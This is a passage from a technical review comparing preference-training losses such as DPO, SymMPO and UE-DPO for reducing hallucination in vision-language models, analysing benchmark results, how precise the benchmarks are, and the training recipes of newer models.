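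SymMPO does best on questions, and plain DPO does best on descriptions. The same is true for the 13-billion-parameter model, which hallucinated in 15.4% of descriptions after DPO, 20.9% after mDPO and 20.4% after SymMPO.

DPO's low accuracy on AMBER may have more to do with how the model answers than with what it sees. AMBER's F1 measures how well a model handles the questions whose right answer is "no". If every response is a clear yes or no, the accuracy a and the F1 together determine N, the share of all questions to which the model correctly answers "no":

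$$N=\frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

For DPO, N is 68% and accuracy is 71%, so only 3% of the questions can have received a correct "yes". The same calculation gives 31% for the model before training, 20% for mDPO and 21% for SymMPO, so DPO seems to have trained the model to answer "no" to almost every question. The calculation is rough, though. The 13-billion-parameter DPO model has an accuracy of 69.2% and an F1 of 84.6, but the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is 81.8. Either some of its responses were neither yes nor no, or the published F1 is an average over several types of question.

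Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's better results on descriptions to errors about fine details in the preference data. DPO was trained on the same response pairs, so this explanation works only if the added terms make those errors more harmful. The anchor term is the most plausible cause, because it raises the likelihood of everything in the preferred response, including errors, but removing it from SymMPO made the descriptions slightly worse.

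DPO's descriptions may simply mention fewer objects. If each faulty description contained exactly one false object, dividing the first Object HalBench rate by the second would give the number of objects per description. That ratio is 1.5 for DPO and 2.0 for mDPO, SymMPO and the original model. The true numbers are higher because some descriptions contain several false objects. But if faulty descriptions contain about as many false objects under each loss, DPO's descriptions mention roughly a quarter fewer objects. AMBER's coverage figure would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues used only AMBER's yes/no questions.

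### How much the data contribute

The same evaluation includes released models that other teams trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. TPO in this table is a 2024 DPO-based method in which the model corrects its own responses topic by topic.

| Method | Training examples | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Liu and colleagues) | 21,400 | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% |
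| SymMPO | 21,400 | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% |
| TPO | 21,400 | 5.0% | 2.76 | 82.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 74,800 | 9.9% | 3.04 | 72.7% |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 6.1% | 2.83 | 81.3% |

TPO is the most useful comparison, because Liu and colleagues took their images and prompts from TPO's dataset and generated new responses. TPO is 10.9 points more accurate than their DPO model on AMBER and scores 0.32 higher on MMHal-Bench. SymMPO beats the same DPO model by 11.3 points and 0.45. Better responses therefore seem to help with questions almost as much as a better loss does, and they help far more with descriptions. The two teams' training settings also differed, which may explain some of TPO's improvement over DPO.

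Dataset size explains little of the difference in results. OPA-DPO does well on every measure with the smallest dataset, although its loss also compares images. RLAIF-V uses ordinary DPO and has the highest MMHal-Bench score. Its accuracy on AMBER is low, but its F1 is 84.4. Liu and colleagues' DPO model shows much the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed UE-DPO, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with two losses on two datasets. This separates the two effects more cleanly:

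| Preference pairs | Loss | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V (5,700) | DPO | 2.26 | 60% | 22.9% |
| RLHF-V (5,700) | UE-DPO | 2.82 | 48% | 17.4% |
| RLAIF-V (16,000) | DPO | 2.73 | 38% | 13.4% |
| RLAIF-V (16,000) | UE-DPO | 2.95 | 37% | 12.5% |

A model trained with plain DPO on the RLAIF-V pairs hallucinates less than one trained with UE-DPO on the RLHF-V pairs. UE-DPO's advantage over DPO also shrinks with the better RLAIF-V data, from 5.5 points to 0.9 on AMBER and from 12 points to 1 on MMHal-Bench.

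UE-DPO reweights words but doesn't contrast images, so it can't show whether good data also make image comparisons unnecessary. Deng and colleagues' tests of IC-VCO give mixed evidence on this. When they replaced synthetic images with edited ones, IC-VCO's lead over DPO narrowed from 1.29 to 0.74 points on LLaVA-OneVision but widened from 2.51 to 2.95 on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave.

Another option is to use the extra images only when making the preference pairs. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) does this with visual cues and synthetic images, then trains on the original image with the ordinary DPO loss.

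### How precise the benchmarks are

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so at a hallucination rate of 45% its margin of error is about 10 points either way. SymMPO leads DPO by six answers, which is within that margin. Object HalBench uses 300 images, which gives a margin of 4 to 5 points at a rate of 20%. SymMPO leads mDPO there by one description, but DPO leads both by about 20, and it also leads both with the larger model. AMBER has more than 14,000 yes/no questions, so the two-point difference between mDPO and SymMPO is probably not due to the choice of questions. It could still be due to variation between training runs, since Liu and colleagues report one result per loss and no spread over repeated runs.

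The judge is another source of error. On MMHal-Bench, any answer that GPT-4 rates below 3 out of 6 counts as a hallucination. To save money, Liu and colleagues replaced HallusionBench's usual GPT-4 judge with DeepSeek-V3, which had also written their training responses. A judge may favour its own style, but this should affect the comparison less here because all three losses used the same responses and the judge only checked answers against a known one.

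Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues give untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B a score of 2.01 on MMHal-Bench, Zou and colleagues give it 2.18, and Liu and colleagues give it 2.26. That range is wider than SymMPO's lead over mDPO. For RLAIF-V, Liu and colleagues report hallucinations in 9.9% of Object HalBench descriptions, Zou and colleagues in 13.7%, and Zhang and colleagues in 16.0%.

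The largest disagreement is on HallusionBench. Liu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both report a question-level accuracy of about 3.9% for untrained LLaVA-1.5, but RLAIF-V raises this to 5.9% in one paper and 26.9% in the other. The difference is far too large for chance and suggests that the two RLAIF-V figures come from different evaluation procedures. Comparing a new method with figures copied from another paper can therefore make it appear much better or worse than it is.

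### Whether the models rely more on the image

A model may hallucinate less because it has learned which statements are often false, rather than because it is making better use of the image. Zou and colleagues tested this with OPPO, their method that ranks a clearer image above the original and the original above a noisy one. They measured how much training widened the gap in average log-probability between accurate and hallucinated text, once with the image and once with text alone.

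With the image, DPO widened the gap by 0.44 and OPPO by 0.50. Without it, DPO widened the gap by 0.53 and OPPO by 0.51. Zou and colleagues take OPPO's smaller change without the image as a sign that it relies less on text than DPO does. But OPPO's improvement was just as large without the image as with it, and an image-contrast term should have produced a clear difference. This is only one piece of evidence, since text alone is an unusual input for a vision-language model.

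Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a more direct measure. Their contextual preference gain (CPG) is the change in the DPO margin Δ when the model receives more information:

$$\mathrm{CPG}=\Delta(\text{full input})-\Delta(\text{reduced input})$$

The full input has an image, a question and a helpful caption, and the reduced input lacks the caption. Models with a higher CPG hallucinated less on Object HalBench and AMBER. For DPO and two of its variants, most CPG values were close to zero, a pattern Ko and colleagues call context blindness.

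That name is somewhat too strong. The model still has the image when the caption is missing, so a model that reads images well gains little from the caption. The correlation between CPG and hallucination may also have another cause. CPG is measured in the same units as the margin, so a method that trains larger margins can have both a higher CPG and fewer hallucinations.

The same measure would test reliance on the image if it used a second image in place of the missing caption. Each margin compares two responses to the same input, so the partition functions cancel. If a change to the policy does not depend on the image, both margins are equal and the CPG is zero. In the earlier car example with β = 0.1, the policy that favours "red" for every picture has a CPG of 0, and the policy that uses the image has a CPG of 0.63.

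Ko and colleagues also train on CPG. Their loss, C²-DPO, is a weighted sum of three terms: DPO on the full input, −log σ(CPG), and DPO on the reduced input. The third term stops the policy from raising CPG just by getting worse without the caption.

### Detail and general ability

In Zou and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-NeXT, the image comparisons reduced hallucination at the cost of some detail:

| Training of LLaVA-NeXT | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Labelled objects covered |
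|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 61.1% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 61.2% |
| mDPO | 28.6% | 57.9% |
| CHiP | 27.2% | 57.6% |
| OPPO | 26.4% | 58.0% |

DPO kept all the detail, and the other three methods lost about three points of coverage. That loss is small compared with the fall in hallucination, so less detailed output probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

The models mostly keep their general ability after training. Zou and colleagues found that scores on MMBench and MMMU, two broad tests of visual knowledge and reasoning, rose or fell by less than a point. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, scores on MMStar, another general benchmark, rose from 33.3 to 33.4 with DPO and to 34.8 with SymMPO.

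The models lose more on narrower tests. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision with six methods on each of two sets of preference pairs. Eleven of the twelve models did worse than the original on both parts of R-Bench, which measures robustness to distorted images, usually by one to three points. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave improved on the same benchmark, so the effect depends on the starting model. The most serious loss is the 12 to 16 point drop in document reading that Zou and colleagues found. Accuracy on TextHalu-Bench, a test of hallucinated text in images, rose slightly with every method, so anyone who checked only that benchmark would have missed the drop.

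### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates readily. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, Zou and colleagues found small gains on Object HalBench and on other benchmarks too. The MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 27.5% before training, 27.0% after DPO, 27.2% after mDPO and 25.4% after OPPO. The largest drop amounts to about two answers. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 21.1% to 20.5% with DPO and 19.2% with OPPO.

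One might conclude that preference losses no longer help, but Zhang and colleagues found large effects on the 3-billion-parameter model of the same family:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 44.4% | 2.62 | 90.0% |
| DPO | 30.6% | 22.6% | 2.53 | 86.2% |
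| UE-DPO | 16.7% | 14.7% | 3.05 | 85.1% |

The strength of training may matter as well as model size. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high and set β to 0.1 instead of 0.5, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. They trained small add-on matrices, which usually need a higher learning rate, so the real difference is probably less than twentyfold. Stronger training also lowered accuracy on AMBER's questions by four to five points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often. They don't report coverage for the descriptions, so some of the fall in hallucination could come from describing less of each image.

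Ko and colleagues also report a clear gain on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. On Object HalBench, C²-DPO cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination by 36% in relative terms, and the share of hallucinated mentions by 60%.

Reasoning models have been harder to improve. Fang and colleagues applied RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO and their own method, C3PO, to five of them and counted hallucinated objects in descriptions of 300 photographs. On average, 40.0% of descriptions contained a hallucination before training, compared with 39.8% after RLAIF-V, 39.2% after OPA-DPO and 36.7% after C3PO. RLAIF-V made two of the five models slightly worse. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO had brought this kind of error below 10% with LLaVA-1.5.

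C3PO improved all five, and its descriptions became longer, so the reduction in errors didn't come from shorter descriptions. It also raised accuracy on AMBER's questions by 1.3 points on average. These gains are consistent but small, and C3PO differs from the other methods mainly in correcting the chain of thought. If the chain already contains the error, training on ordinary descriptions may not correct it.

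Newer models may also have less to gain because their developers have already used preference training. LLaVA-1.5 had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Qwen2.5-VL then went through DPO as well before its release, according to its technical report. For Qwen2.5-VL, another round of DPO on a few thousand pairs adds to the preference training it has already had.

### What developers now use

Developers of open vision-language models have moved from using preference losses alone towards reinforcement learning, often combining the two. InternVL3 used MPO after supervised fine-tuning. Its successor, InternVL3.5, kept MPO as a first stage and added online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own new responses. The technical report for Qwen3-VL describes supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models, and then reinforcement learning on both tasks with checkable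 answers and more general tasks.

The order of training stages in InternVL3.5 resembles that of the text-only Tülu 3. Multimodal recipes like InternVL3.5's compare or reward responses to a given image. Image-contrast and symmetric terms have mostly remained research methods, tested by briefly training models that others have released.
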